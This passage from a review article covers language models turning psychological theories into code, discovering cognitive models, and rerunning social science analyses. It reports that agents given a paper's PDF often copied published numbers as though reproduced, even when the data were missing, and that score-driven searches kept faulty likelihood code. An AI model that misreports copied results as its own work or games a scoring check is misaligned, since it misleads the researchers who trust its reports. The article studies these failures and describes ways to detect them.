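The modeller chooses h, the size of each step, and λ, the strength of the pull back toward the start. The state stops changing when its distance from the start equals (h/λ) × response. Panossian varied h/λ from 1.25 to 20. A program that always responds with 0.1 would settle 0.125 from its start at the lowest ratio and 2 from it at the highest. Across the rules with a leak, between 40.7% and 100% of runs settled. With immediate feedback and no leak or limit, the share of runs that escaped to extreme values rose from 56.2% to 90.7% as h increased from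 0.25 to 1.

These percentages apply to a very restricted kind of program. Panossian found 68 candidate psychological models with published code, but none fitted the trial's format exactly.

### Is the theory vague or the translator unreliable?

The programs may differ because the statements allow several readings, because the language models misread them, or both. Panossian did not check the programs against the source theories, so his results can't distinguish between these explanations, though other comparisons could.

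One way to separate language models' errors from ambiguity in a theory is to give several models a text that leaves nothing open, so that any disagreement comes from the models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 224 programming problems that each had a single correct behaviour. Only 40% of the programs were fully correct, and 41% failed even a few basic tests. These are not typical error rates, because the study excluded very easy and very hard problems and stronger models now exist, but they show that language models can produce conflicting programs from a clear text.

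*VISA* (2026) presents a format that describes a simulation model in eight tables. Its developers used these tables to rebuild two published simulations in another programming language. A researcher could use the tables as a control by giving an agent the tables in some requests and the original article in others. If the resulting models differed only when the agent worked from the article, that would suggest the article's wording was the cause.

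Another approach is to settle one open choice and see whether the disagreement disappears. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, has a language model name the choice, write two throwaway programs that differ only on that point, and find an input for which they give different results. A person then picks the result they want. In the earlier example of stress and support, a stress level of 3 would separate models A and B, which give 7 and 6. Across 40 small programming tasks, two language models found a separating input for 92.5% of the choices. All 210 programs written under a recorded decision followed it for that input.

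When programs built from the same theory differ on a point, the theorist should decide what the theory means there. If the programs agree once the theorist has answered, the text was unclear. If they still differ on that point, the translator caused the difference. The theorist may also have no answer, which would show that the theory is unfinished and not just badly worded.

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes software that rewrites a problem description until the programs generated from it behave alike and pass the examples it contains. Theories rarely come with worked examples, and without them a rewrite could make every program agree on a reading that the theorist never intended.

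Repeating a request is a poor way to find vague wording, because a language model can misread it the same way every time, and a researcher who saw only the matching programs would think the text was clear. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 the same programming tasks many times. One task was to find the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The language models kept writing programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. In one set of simple tasks, more than 10% produced the same wrong reading every time, and deliberately vague wording raised the share to over 50%.

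Using several language models reveals more disagreement than rerunning one. Mitsui cites a study called Orchid in which programs written from vague descriptions behaved differently on 28% of inputs when the same model wrote them and on 57% when different models did. But the extra disagreement could reflect errors as well as alternative readings, so someone still has to examine the programs. *ODD+LLM* measures more systematically the range of outcomes that a simulation's description permits. Muelder and Filatova did something similar by hand and found that information campaigns would reduce adoption in one version and barely affect it in the other two.

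The most informative comparison would be to have the theorist, or several experts, judge each program without knowing where it came from. If they accept two programs that behave differently, the theory is vague. If they reject one because it contradicts the text, the translator made a mistake. Disagreement among the experts would also be evidence that the theory is vague.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of a faithful program

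Suppose a sentence has one faithful reading and one mistaken one, and each of three language models picks the mistaken one 30% of the time. If they choose independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. But if they learned the same habit from similar text, they always agree and are still wrong 30% of the time, so asking three is no better than asking one.

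In practice, language models' errors are partly correlated. Nogueira and colleagues found that taking the majority result of three programs gave 43% of the improvement in reliability expected if the programs' errors were independent. The figure was 27% when all three programs came from the same language model.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the specification of a missile-defence program to agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. They traced some of the shared errors to their source.

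Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the faulty method wrongly rejects the points. The mistake appeared in programs from several companies' models and in all three programming languages. Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles. They could identify the geometry mistake because they had a correct reference program, which a theory in prose lacks.

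Similar training text is a plausible cause of shared errors, but it can't be the only one. When 27 people programmed the same specification in 1986, their errors also coincided far more often than expected by chance, again mostly in the geometry. Another cause is that some parts of a task are easy to get wrong. Agreement still has some value, since taking the majority of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

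A language model may have learned a famous theory partly from other people's programs of it. All three of Muelder and Filatova's versions of Ajzen's theory treat control as whether a household can afford the panels, but Ajzen meant the control that people believe they have, including confidence in their own ability. Two language models that learned from programs like these might both make the same substitution and produce matching programs.

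SPECFORM left out the theory's name, which makes the language models less likely to recall the theory from their training data. A stronger test would change a statement so that it contradicts the usual version of the theory. If the programs still follow the usual version, the models are recalling it instead of translating the text they were given.

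## Building models of behaviour and testing them on data

Nobody could say which of Panossian's 320 programs was right, because he had only a text to compare them with. With records of what people did, researchers can also test a program's predictions. If a program predicts that people will stay with a winning option and they keep leaving it, the program is wrong about those people, however faithfully it follows the theory. Vague wording in the theory is also less of a problem, since a researcher can program several readings of a sentence and see which one predicts best.

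In this work, the language model usually receives a description of an experiment and some of the participants' choices, and has to come up with a theory itself instead of translating one that someone else chose. It proposes a program, and ordinary statistical software adjusts the program's parameters to fit people's choices as closely as possible. The software then scores the program's predictions, ideally on choices held back from the fitting, and the score guides the language model's next proposal.

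### Scoring a program

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, A and B. In a common theory of learning, people keep an estimate of each machine's value and move it part of the way towards each new result:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. A second equation turns the two values into a prediction:

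probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

With β at 0, the person picks at random. The larger β is, the more reliably they pick the machine with the higher value.

Say both values start at 0.5, α is 0.4 and β is 5. The person picks A and wins, picks A again and loses, then switches to B and wins. The program gives these three choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.60, which multiply to 0.22. This product is the likelihood, the probability that the program assigns to the person's actual choices. Tossing a coin for each choice would give 0.125.

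Fitting means searching for the parameter values that make the observed choices most likely. Setting α to 1 and β to 10 raises the likelihood to 0.49 and describes a person who cares only about the latest result from each machine. But suppose the person's fourth choice, which the software held back from the fitting, is A.

| Parameters | Likelihood of the three fitted choices | Probability of the held-back choice |
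|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4, β = 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| α = 1, β = 10 | 0.49 | 0.00005 |

The version that fitted better gave the wrong answer a probability of almost 1. Over thousands of choices, the product of the probabilities becomes too small to work with, so researchers add up their logarithms instead. On the held-back choice, the version that fitted better scores −10 and the other scores −1.6, where a higher score is better.

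Another way to discourage overfitting is to charge for each parameter. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) does this:

BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of choices) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

Here a lower score is better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

### Four classic experiments

In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues ran the loop on data from four published experiments. Their system, GeCCo, put some participants' choices in the prompt, used a second group's to fit and score the candidate programs, and kept a third group's for the final comparison. Each run had ten rounds, with three new programs per round. After every round, the language model received the best program so far and a list of the parameters it had already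 tried.

They used three open language models that newer ones have long surpassed: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The table compares the best generated program for each task with the best model from the literature.

| Task | Published model | BIC, published | BIC, generated | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two products from four experts' ratings | Weighted sum of the ratings | 52.0 | 39.4 | Llama |
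| Learn which of two options pays more | Separate learning rates for good and bad news | 85.2 | 78.0 | Llama |
| Plan two steps ahead to find a reward | Mixture of habit and planning | 437.4 | 432.5 | R1 |
| Learn the right response to three or six items | Slow learning plus short-term memory | 275.2 | 267.3 | Llama |

The generated programs had the lower score on all four tasks, but the planning result could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The largest relative gain, on the product task, came from using fewer parameters. Llama's program replaced the published model's four weights with a single parameter, which sets where people fall between relying on the most accurate expert and counting all four equally. Each participant made 96 choices, so the BIC penalty for the three extra weights is 3 × ln(96), or 13.7 points. That is more than the 12.6-point gap between the models, so the published model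 fitted the choices slightly better.

Feedback mattered most to the search. Removing it from the prompt worsened the scores by about 17 points, compared with 13 for removing the participants' data and 10 for removing the task description.

To estimate how much of people's behaviour was left to explain, Rmus and colleagues also compared the generated programs with Centaur, a large model trained on human choices from many psychology experiments. They treated Centaur's predictions as an upper limit on how well behaviour could be predicted. The programs matched Centaur on two tasks and beat it on the other two. On the learning task, their average error was about half of Centaur's, so Centaur was almost certainly not an upper limit there.

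### High scores from faulty programs

GeCCo's language models wrote both the theory and the code that calculates the likelihood, so a mistake in that code can look like a discovery. For example, if a program gives both options a probability of 0.9, every choice gets a high likelihood.

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, found such errors when they compared GeCCo with their own system, DisCo, in experiments with the small language model Qwen2.5-32B. On each of three tasks, only three of GeCCo's five runs ended with a valid program. Some of the invalid programs had probabilities that did not sum to one, and some used the participant's choice to predict that same choice. The winning programs that Rmus and colleagues published probably do not have the second fault, because the researchers also had those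 programs generate their own choices, which resembled people's.

In DisCo, the language model supplies only the choice probabilities, and fixed code does the scoring. A validator also alters later data to check that earlier predictions stay the same. Without such checks, a search that rewards only the score will keep faulty programs. When Kwon and colleagues switched the validator off on the planning task, the average BIC improved from 221 to 199 but varied widely between runs. About 14% of the accepted programs gave different answers to the same input, and 2% used the choice they were supposed to predict.

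The comparison also shows how much the results depend on which data the software holds out. Kwon and colleagues fitted each person's parameters to the first half of their choices and scored the programs on the second half. On a memory task, GeCCo's valid programs scored between 803 and 864 and DisCo's between 53 and 59. Kwon and colleagues think DisCo did better partly because it selects programs by the same kind of split, while GeCCo fits and scores them on the same choices.

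### AUTO-PSYCH

A fixed dataset may not contain the choices that would distinguish two theories. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system that recruits participants and runs new experiments online. The first version, from June 2026, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenCode scaffold to study what makes a series of coin flips look random. Most people find HTHHHTH more random than HTHTHTH, although a fair coin produces both equally often. Participants saw two sequences and picked the one that looked more random.

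The system started with four programs based on theories from the literature. Its inner loop tries to improve on them using the data it already has:

1. An agent called the theorist states a hypothesis in a few sentences and then writes it as a program.
2. Statistical software fits the program and estimates how well it would predict held-back choices.
3. A second agent, the critic, writes tests of the best program. It might measure how often people choose the sequence with the longer streak, for instance. The software calculates each measure for the real participants and for many sets of choices simulated from the program.
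4. The theorist receives the measures on which people and program clearly differ, and proposes new programs to fix them.

The outer loop selects the next questions for participants by finding pairs of sequences for which the surviving programs make different predictions. If two programs are equally plausible, there is one bit of uncertainty about which is right. A single answer removes about half a bit if one program predicts that 90% of people will choose the left sequence and the other predicts 10%, but it removes none if both predict 70%. The system picks the pairs with the highest expected information gain, puts the experiment online, recruits participants through the platform Prolific and passes their answers to the inner loop.

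Nobody knows the correct theory for real people, so Prystawski and colleagues first tested the system on simulated participants. They removed a theory from the starting set and had the simulated participants follow it. In repeated trials, the system's best program came closer to the removed theory's predictions than the best remaining starting program. The system did even better with four "alien" theories that no psychologist would propose, such as one in which a sequence looks more random the more heads it contains. These theories may have been easier to find because they are so simple. The system was notably worse at recovering theories without the inner loop.

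They then ran the system three times with real participants. Each run had three experiments of 40 people, and collecting the data for each experiment took less than an hour. Every run produced a program that predicted people's judgments better than the starting programs did, though the third run's was only slightly better. Across all the data, the best program explained 66% of the variation in how people judged the pairs, compared with 56% for the best starting program. Even a perfect theory could have explained only about 80%, because people's answers were inconsistent.

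### Three domains and a test on new people

The December 2026 version repeated the coin-flip study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added two domains. In the number game, people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge whether another number belongs with them. Claude chose its experiments for this game from 272,700 existing answers and recruited no participants. In reference games, people guess which of several pictures a speaker means by a single word. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the reference-game experiments with about 1,800 participants.

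The system again recovered theories removed from the starting set in all three domains, although in reference games Prystawski and colleagues tested only the inner loop. With human data, every run ended with a program that fitted better than the starting ones but was also more complicated. In the coin-flip study, the published scores imply that the final programs had 14 to 17 general parameters, compared with 5 in the best starting program. Claude could also give each participant their own parameter values, so part of the gain may come from describing how people differ rather than from a better theory of randomness.

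The strongest evidence comes from a preregistered experiment on reference games, in which 1,108 new people made 14,404 choices. The first run's winner beat the best starting program by 198 points of summed log probability (standard error 35). The third run's winner was 61 points ahead (standard error 23). The second run's winner was only 8 points ahead (standard error 24), so its advantage may not be real. Even the largest gain is small per choice, equivalent to raising a predicted probability from 0.500 to 0.507. The starting programs were hard to beat, though, because ten of the twelve had come from the system's own inner loop and only two from textbooks.

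*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to study how people choose products by expert ratings. Two agents each defended a theory and designed experiments whose results that theory should predict better than its rival. After each cycle, the system revised the weaker theory. After ten experiments with 25 people each, it arrived at a theory of diminishing returns, in which the step from 0 to 1 on a rating scale counts for more than the step from 4 to 5.

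Jagadish and colleagues preregistered this prediction and tested it on 100 new people. When one product had the advantage at the low end of the scale and the other had an equal advantage at the high end, people chose the first product 58% of the time. In another test, the researchers moved a whole set of ratings up the scale, which should have weakened people's preferences. The share choosing the expected product fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

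### What good predictions leave unsettled

Programs based on different theories can predict equally well. In the June coin-flip study, the first two runs of AUTO-PSYCH ended with theories in which people compare a sequence with a mental picture of a typical random one. The third ended with a theory in which people weigh how likely a fair coin is to produce the sequence compared with a more regular process. These are quite different accounts of the mind, but their predictions for a typical pair of sequences differed by at most nine percentage points. A single run would have produced only one of these accounts and given no sign of the other.

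Tests on simulated data show how a wrong theory can come out best. Rmus and colleagues simulated people who tend to repeat their last choice regardless of what it earned them. GeCCo never found this tendency. In its best program, people gradually forget the value of the option they did not choose, which also leads them to repeat their choices. The original simulated people picked the better option 69% of the time, compared with 68% for people simulated from the wrong program. An experiment could distinguish the two theories, but someone would first have to think of comparing them.

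It is also hard to tell whether a language model worked out a theory from the data or remembered it. Wulff and Mata call this an open question, but they take it as a sign of novelty that some of GeCCo's programs differed from existing models. Rmus and colleagues found no evidence that Llama had memorised their prompts. Their check covered only the description of the experiment and the sample code, so Llama could still have read about the theories elsewhere. R1's winning program for the planning task resembles one of the candidates in the paper that supplied the data. Jagadish and colleagues point out that AutoCog's diminishing returns also resemble prospect theory, one of the best-known theories of human decisions.

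The recovery of alien theories is good evidence against pure recall, but familiar ideas still seem to come more easily. AutoCog recovered several odd strategies within five cycles but needed 20 to approximate two others, including always going against the majority of the experts. A remembered theory can also be true. The preregistered test supports diminishing returns wherever Gemini got the idea, although the discovery is less impressive if Gemini recalled it.

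Finally, a program may predict well without implementing its verbal theory. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog checks whether the code runs and predicts the data, but not whether it matches the theory. In simulations of people who made no random errors, AutoCog's best programs made practically the same choices as the true strategy. Yet a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the final theories an average score of only 0.70 out of 1 for how closely they matched the true mechanism.

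The theories that these systems are meant to outperform can also be imprecise. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge a sequence by how well it represents a random process, but they gave no precise model. Prystawski and colleagues had to choose one, and in June their version explained 51% of the variation in people's judgements. The program that outperformed it, explaining 66%, also compares each sequence's share of heads and rate of switching with a mental prototype. It differs mainly in using a more flexible formula for the distance between them, so it is arguably another version of Kahneman and Tversky's idea.

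## Rerunning an economics paper from its own data and code

In September 2025, Ethan Mollick tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an economics paper based on several experiments. He writes in One Useful Thing that he first told the model to "replicate the findings in this paper from the dataset they uploaded", to do the work itself, and to do what it could if a full replication was impossible. The only other help he gave was a second prompt asking for "the full interactions", presumably the regressions that test whether one effect depends on another.

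The economists had written their code in Stata, a commercial statistics program common in economics. Claude translated it into Python and reported that the findings reproduced. Mollick spot-checked the results, had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro repeat the exercise, and found no problems.

The trial shows that a 2025 model could do the whole job on at least one real paper, but not how often it could do so. Mollick had similarly good results with several other papers, but some were too large to upload or had problems in their data, and he gives no count. Human checkers also succeed most of the time (85% in the project by Brodeur and colleagues), so one success is not surprising if the package is in good order. Claude translated the original code, so it would have carried over any mistakes in that code.

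### From the published table to a matching number

Suppose the economists who studied the training course publish their replication package, and an agent has to reproduce the 0.08 in their main table. This takes four steps, any of which can fail: finding the number in the paper, finding the script that produces it, getting that script to run, and comparing the output with the table.

The first difficulty is the amount of material. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 112 social science papers averaging 29 pages. The average package of data and code had 142 files and took up 4.2 gigabytes. An agent can't read all of that at once, so it usually starts with the paper, the list of files and the README, which explains how to run the code.

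The README may not explain which script produces which table, or what order to run the scripts in. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a package in which one script creates a data file and another loads it to draw a figure. If an agent runs the second script first, that script either stops because the file is missing or produces the wrong figure.

Next, the agent repairs the economists' script, which might load the wage records from a folder that existed only on one author's laptop, or use an add-on package that the agent's computer doesn't have. These faults are easy to notice because they stop the script. A repair that changes the analysis is more dangerous. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, give an example from their work on 92 political science studies. After a regression, Stata marks the observations it used, and later commands can refer to that mark.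 When their software skipped a failed regression, the mark was no longer valid, so later commands could use the wrong observations. Xu and Yang had to change how the software disabled commands.

A script can also run without leaving anything to compare. Some scripts only display a figure on the screen, so the agent has to add code to save it. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Stata wrote its error messages to a log file instead of the terminal. One agent saw an empty terminal and concluded that the script did not produce consistent results.

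Comparing the rerun results with the published ones can also go wrong. One agent wrote a faulty comparison script and reported a mismatch between results that agreed. Rounding can also create mismatches. One paper in the collection reported 3.848456 as 3.9, apparently because it was rounded to 3.85 and then rounded again. An agent has to decide whether such a discrepancy is a failed reproduction or a mistake in the write-up.

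### Repairing code that researchers broke on purpose

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, tested how well agents repair code when the correct output is known. They took five studies with working code in the statistical language R and damaged that code to create 130 test cases. The easy cases had wrong paths, missing packages or typos. The medium ones added faults such as outdated packages and missing variables. The hard ones were missing whole functions or blocks of code, so agents had to work out part of the analysis to repair them. A repair counted only if the output matched the original.

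They compared two ways of using a language model. In the first, a program sent the model the broken script and the error message, ran the corrected script the model returned, and repeated this up to five times. In the second, the model worked as an agent for up to 20 minutes, opening files and rerunning the code as it chose. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Coder, an open model, with the fullest version of the prompt in the first column.

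| Damage | Prompting | Agent in OpenCode | Agent in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Medium | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Hard | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

Claude Code is only the scaffold here. Every column used Qwen3-Coder as the model, so the gap of 13 to 15 percentage points between the last two columns comes from the software around the model. The gap between prompting and agents is harder to interpret because the agents could also make more attempts.

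With prompting alone, the amount of context mattered most in the hard cases. GPT-4o repaired 42.9% of them when it saw only the script and the error log, and 71.4% when it also had the paper, the supporting scripts and more detailed instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-4o with little context, but was only slightly ahead with the fuller context, at 73.5%.

These rates probably overstate the agents' ability. Shah and colleagues damaged code that they knew could work and all the data was present, whereas a real package may lack a file that no agent can reconstruct. Five studies is also a very small sample. The agents could have opened the correct outputs, although the logs showed that none did so before finishing its repair.

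### Early tests with GPT-4o

In 2025, Hu and colleagues set a harder task. They gave an agent a paper, its reproduction package and a list of findings, and asked it to score how well the findings reproduce, from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means the main findings can't be reproduced, 2 means the code has minor errors, 3 means the only problems are small reporting errors, such as in rounding, and 4 means everything reproduces. The correct scores came from published reports by human checkers.

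All three agents ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The best one gave the right score for 21.4% of the papers, less than the 25% expected from picking scores at random. More than half of its attempts produced no valid score. Hu and colleagues then added instructions based on the failures they had seen, such as where to find Stata's error messages, and accuracy rose to 36.6%. That is still below the 43% a program would get by always answering 4, which was the right score for 48 of the 112 papers.

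PaperRepro, also running on GPT-4o, splits the work between several agents. One installs the software and plans the order of the scripts, another runs them and saves the results, and a third compares those results with the paper. It scored 44.6%, getting two more papers right than always answering 4 would have. Zhang and colleagues also corrected 13 faulty entries in the benchmark. On the corrected version, PaperRepro scored 50.9%, while always answering 4 would have scored 45.5%.

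PaperRepro wrongly reported that the main findings of 32 papers could not be reproduced. In 14 cases it failed to set up the software, and in 7 it chose the wrong script or the wrong order. In another 6 the code ran, but the system could not match the output to the right table or had not saved it. Accuracy was 75% for packages that had clear instructions and needed few repairs, and 33% for the most difficult ones. PaperRepro also recognised only 14% of the papers with minor coding errors, which better installation would not fix.

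### Keeping the language model away from the numbers

In the March 2026 version of their study, Xu and Yang gave the language model, Claude, a narrower role. It decides which step comes next, reads error messages and chooses among known repairs. Ordinary code does all the calculation, so the same version of the workflow always produces the same numbers from the same package. Claude can suggest a repair for a new kind of fault, but a person reviews it before it becomes part of the next version.

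The workflow downloads the package, repairs it, runs all the code and records every regression. A model that can read images extracts the coefficients from the paper's tables. The software rounds each calculated coefficient to the same number of decimals as the published one and checks whether they are equal. For example, a calculated 0.0762 would match a published 0.08, but 0.0743 would not. A paper counts as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in the regression tables of its main text has a match.

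For example, the package for a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia contained 25 Stata scripts. The workflow matched 31 of 35 coefficients in less than four minutes. The other four depended on survey data that the public package did not include.

Xu and Yang ran the workflow on 384 papers from three leading political science journals, taking eight papers per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 109 had no replication package and 24 had restricted data. Of the remaining 251, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible, so missing packages were a much bigger obstacle than broken code. Xu and Yang estimate that the share of all papers in the three journals that were fully reproducible rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted rules on sharing data and code to 79.8% afterwards.

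Of the 14 papers that could not be fully reproduced despite having usable material, most lacked a data file or some of the code. Xu and Yang attribute four of the 14 cases to limits of the workflow, and only one to a mismatch between the paper's numbers and its code's output. The workflow also repaired faults in ten replication packages, such as missing add-ons and a misnamed column, and nine of the ten then reproduced in full.

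The 94.4% may be slightly too high, because the software looks for each published coefficient among everything the code calculated. If a paper reports two decimals, there are only 41 possible values between −0.20 and 0.20, so a package that runs hundreds of regressions could easily produce the right number in the wrong regression. Xu and Yang reduce this risk by using each calculated coefficient only once, but a chance match would still count as a success, and the human review they describe covered the failures. They also don't require standard errors to match. If the training course's 0.08 reproduced with a standard error of 0.06 instead of 0.03, the result would no longer be significant, but the paper would still pass.

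### SocSci-Repro-Bench

An agent may fail to reproduce a paper because it makes a mistake or because the replication package has a problem. To rule out problems with the package in their benchmark, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, ran each package by hand three times and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time. They dropped one question, for example, because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38.

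The June 2026 version has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, but none from economics. In most tasks, the agent has to report a number from a table or read a figure, and 29 are yes-or-no questions whose answers it could guess. In ten tasks the necessary data are missing, and the right answer is "No Data". For example, the package for a study of people who cheat on surveys contains the German sample but not the American one, so nobody can calculate from it how many Americans cheated.

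The researchers removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the packages, and blocked web searches. They left the faults in the code. But they told the agents which main scripts to run and which to skip, so the agents had less work matching tables to scripts.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, averaged over three runs. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Both models have since been superseded. The scores fall to 78.0% and 35.8% if a paper counts only when all its tasks are right. Much of that fall is expected because the papers have about four tasks each. An agent that gets each task right 93.4% of the time, independently, would get all four right 76% of the time. The same calculation for Codex gives 15%, well below its actual 35.8%, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain papers.

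One reason is that when a package won't run, every task that depends on it fails. Codex gave no answer in 17.8% of tasks, while Claude Code always gave one. An earlier draft of the study, *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, includes examples of what stopped Codex. Some scripts worked only inside RStudio, a program for writing R code, and another used a command since removed from a Python library. Even when Codex answered, about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

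The comparison between the two agents is not entirely fair because they had different instructions. Codex scored only 47.2% with the instructions written for Claude Code, so the researchers gave it longer ones that required it to write a new script preserving the original analysis and to convert any Stata code to R. Writing a new script is riskier than repairing the original, though still easier than working from the paper without any code, as Kohler and colleagues had agents do. Codex failed to run the code in 38.9% of the Stata tasks and 9.6% of the R tasks.

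Codex was nearly as good as Claude Code at inferring the studies' research questions from the anonymised packages, with 70.0% correct compared with 73.5%. This suggests that Codex's main weakness was in getting the code to run and identifying the right result.

It is unclear how well these scores carry over to economics. Only 7 of the 54 papers used Stata alone, compared with 63 of the 112 in REPRO-Bench, which consists largely of economics and political science. Claude Code got 94.4% of the Stata tasks right, but there were only 36. A test on the scale of the one by Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, which covers thousands of articles, would provide much better evidence for economics.

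### Did the agents remember the answers?

The papers are public, so their results may be in the models' training data. Alizadeh and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways.

To check whether the agents were relying on memory, the researchers first asked them to identify each paper from its anonymised package. Claude Code correctly gave the title, authors, journal and year for 6 of the 54 papers, and Codex for none. Codex still answered most of the tasks correctly, which it could hardly have done from memory without recognising any of the papers. The researchers also compared papers published before and after each model's training data ended, since agents relying on memory should do worse on the newer ones. Claude Code scored 93.3% on the older papers and 96.2% on the newer ones, and Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%.

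The third test suggests the opposite. It used 28 social science packages from CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, which are easier to run because they come with a complete software environment. Both agents answered every question correctly when the titles and authors were visible. When the researchers removed these details, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that visible names inflate the scores, because agents may retrieve or infer answers instead of running the analysis. This is plausible, but removing the details may also have made the packages harder to run. The share of tasks in which Codex produced no answer rose from zero to 16.7%, which accounts for most of the drop in its score. Either way, scores from packages that name the paper are less trustworthy. The SocSci-Repro-Bench packages had the names removed, so the agents' memory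 of the papers probably explains little of that result.

### When the agent can read the published results

An agent given the paper doesn't need to remember its results, so the researchers repeated the test with the paper's PDF in each folder. In a further test, they also added a prompt that pushed the agents to confirm the published results. The prompt, printed in full in the earlier draft, begins with a request for honesty about uncertainty, followed by an instruction to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the paper's.

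| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, "No Data" tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, "No Data" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Data, code and PDF | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, PDF and confirming prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Including the PDF improved the overall scores a little, but it made the agents much less reliable when the data were missing. Both agents recognised every such case without the paper, but Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts (ten tasks, three runs each) when it had the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. In the survey study, that would mean copying the published share of American cheaters and presenting it as a reproduction.

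The effect of the confirming prompt is not entirely clear. Claude Code scored 100% without the paper, 63.3% with the PDF alone, and 70.0% with the confirming prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues compare the 70.0% with the 100%, but the PDF alone had already lowered the score, and the prompt didn't lower it further. Codex did get worse, from 3 wrong answers in 30 attempts to 12. With only ten tasks, neither agent's figures are precise. The test also can't show whether agents would adjust a regression until it agreed with the paper, because the original code already gives the published result in all the other tasks.

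Codex's higher overall score is hard to interpret for the same reason. The confirming prompt cut the share of tasks that Codex left unanswered from 17.8% to 0.5%. Codex may have worked harder at repairing the code, as Alizadeh and colleagues suggest. But every correct number in the benchmark is also the published number, so an agent with the PDF can get the same mark by copying an answer as by calculating it.

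Anyone using an agent to check papers can avoid this problem by withholding the published results until the agent has saved its own, then comparing the two with ordinary code. The agent may still need the methods section to navigate the package, but it doesn't need the tables. In Mollick's trial, Claude had the whole paper from the start, so it could have computed a correct number from the data or copied it from the paper. To find out which, someone would have to run Claude's Python code and check whether it produces the number.

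## Rebuilding the analysis without the original code

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the findings of Mollick's economics paper, it had the economists' Stata code to translate. Without that code, an agent has to work out every choice from the article's description of its methods. Suppose the economists who studied the training course wrote that they regressed log wages in 2018 on taking the course, controlling for age, schooling and earlier pay. An agent still has to decide whether wages are hourly or monthly, whether schooling means years or the highest qualification, and which year's earlier pay to use. People without a job in 2018 are a bigger problem because their wage is zero, and zero has no logarithm. The economists may have dropped them, or added a small amount to every wage to keep them in. The choice changes what the regression measures, since a course can also raise people's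 pay by getting them into work.

If each of these four choices had two reasonable options, there would be 16 versions of the analysis, and an agent that guessed would pick the economists' version one time in 16. Real articles involve many more choices. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) analysed finance and accounting papers and found a median of 26 choices with 215 options between them.

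### Hiding the code and the results

Kohler and colleagues built the main test of this kind and first published it in April 2026 as *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. In early trials, their agents could see the published results and often copied them, so the final version keeps the article, its results and its code away from the agents.

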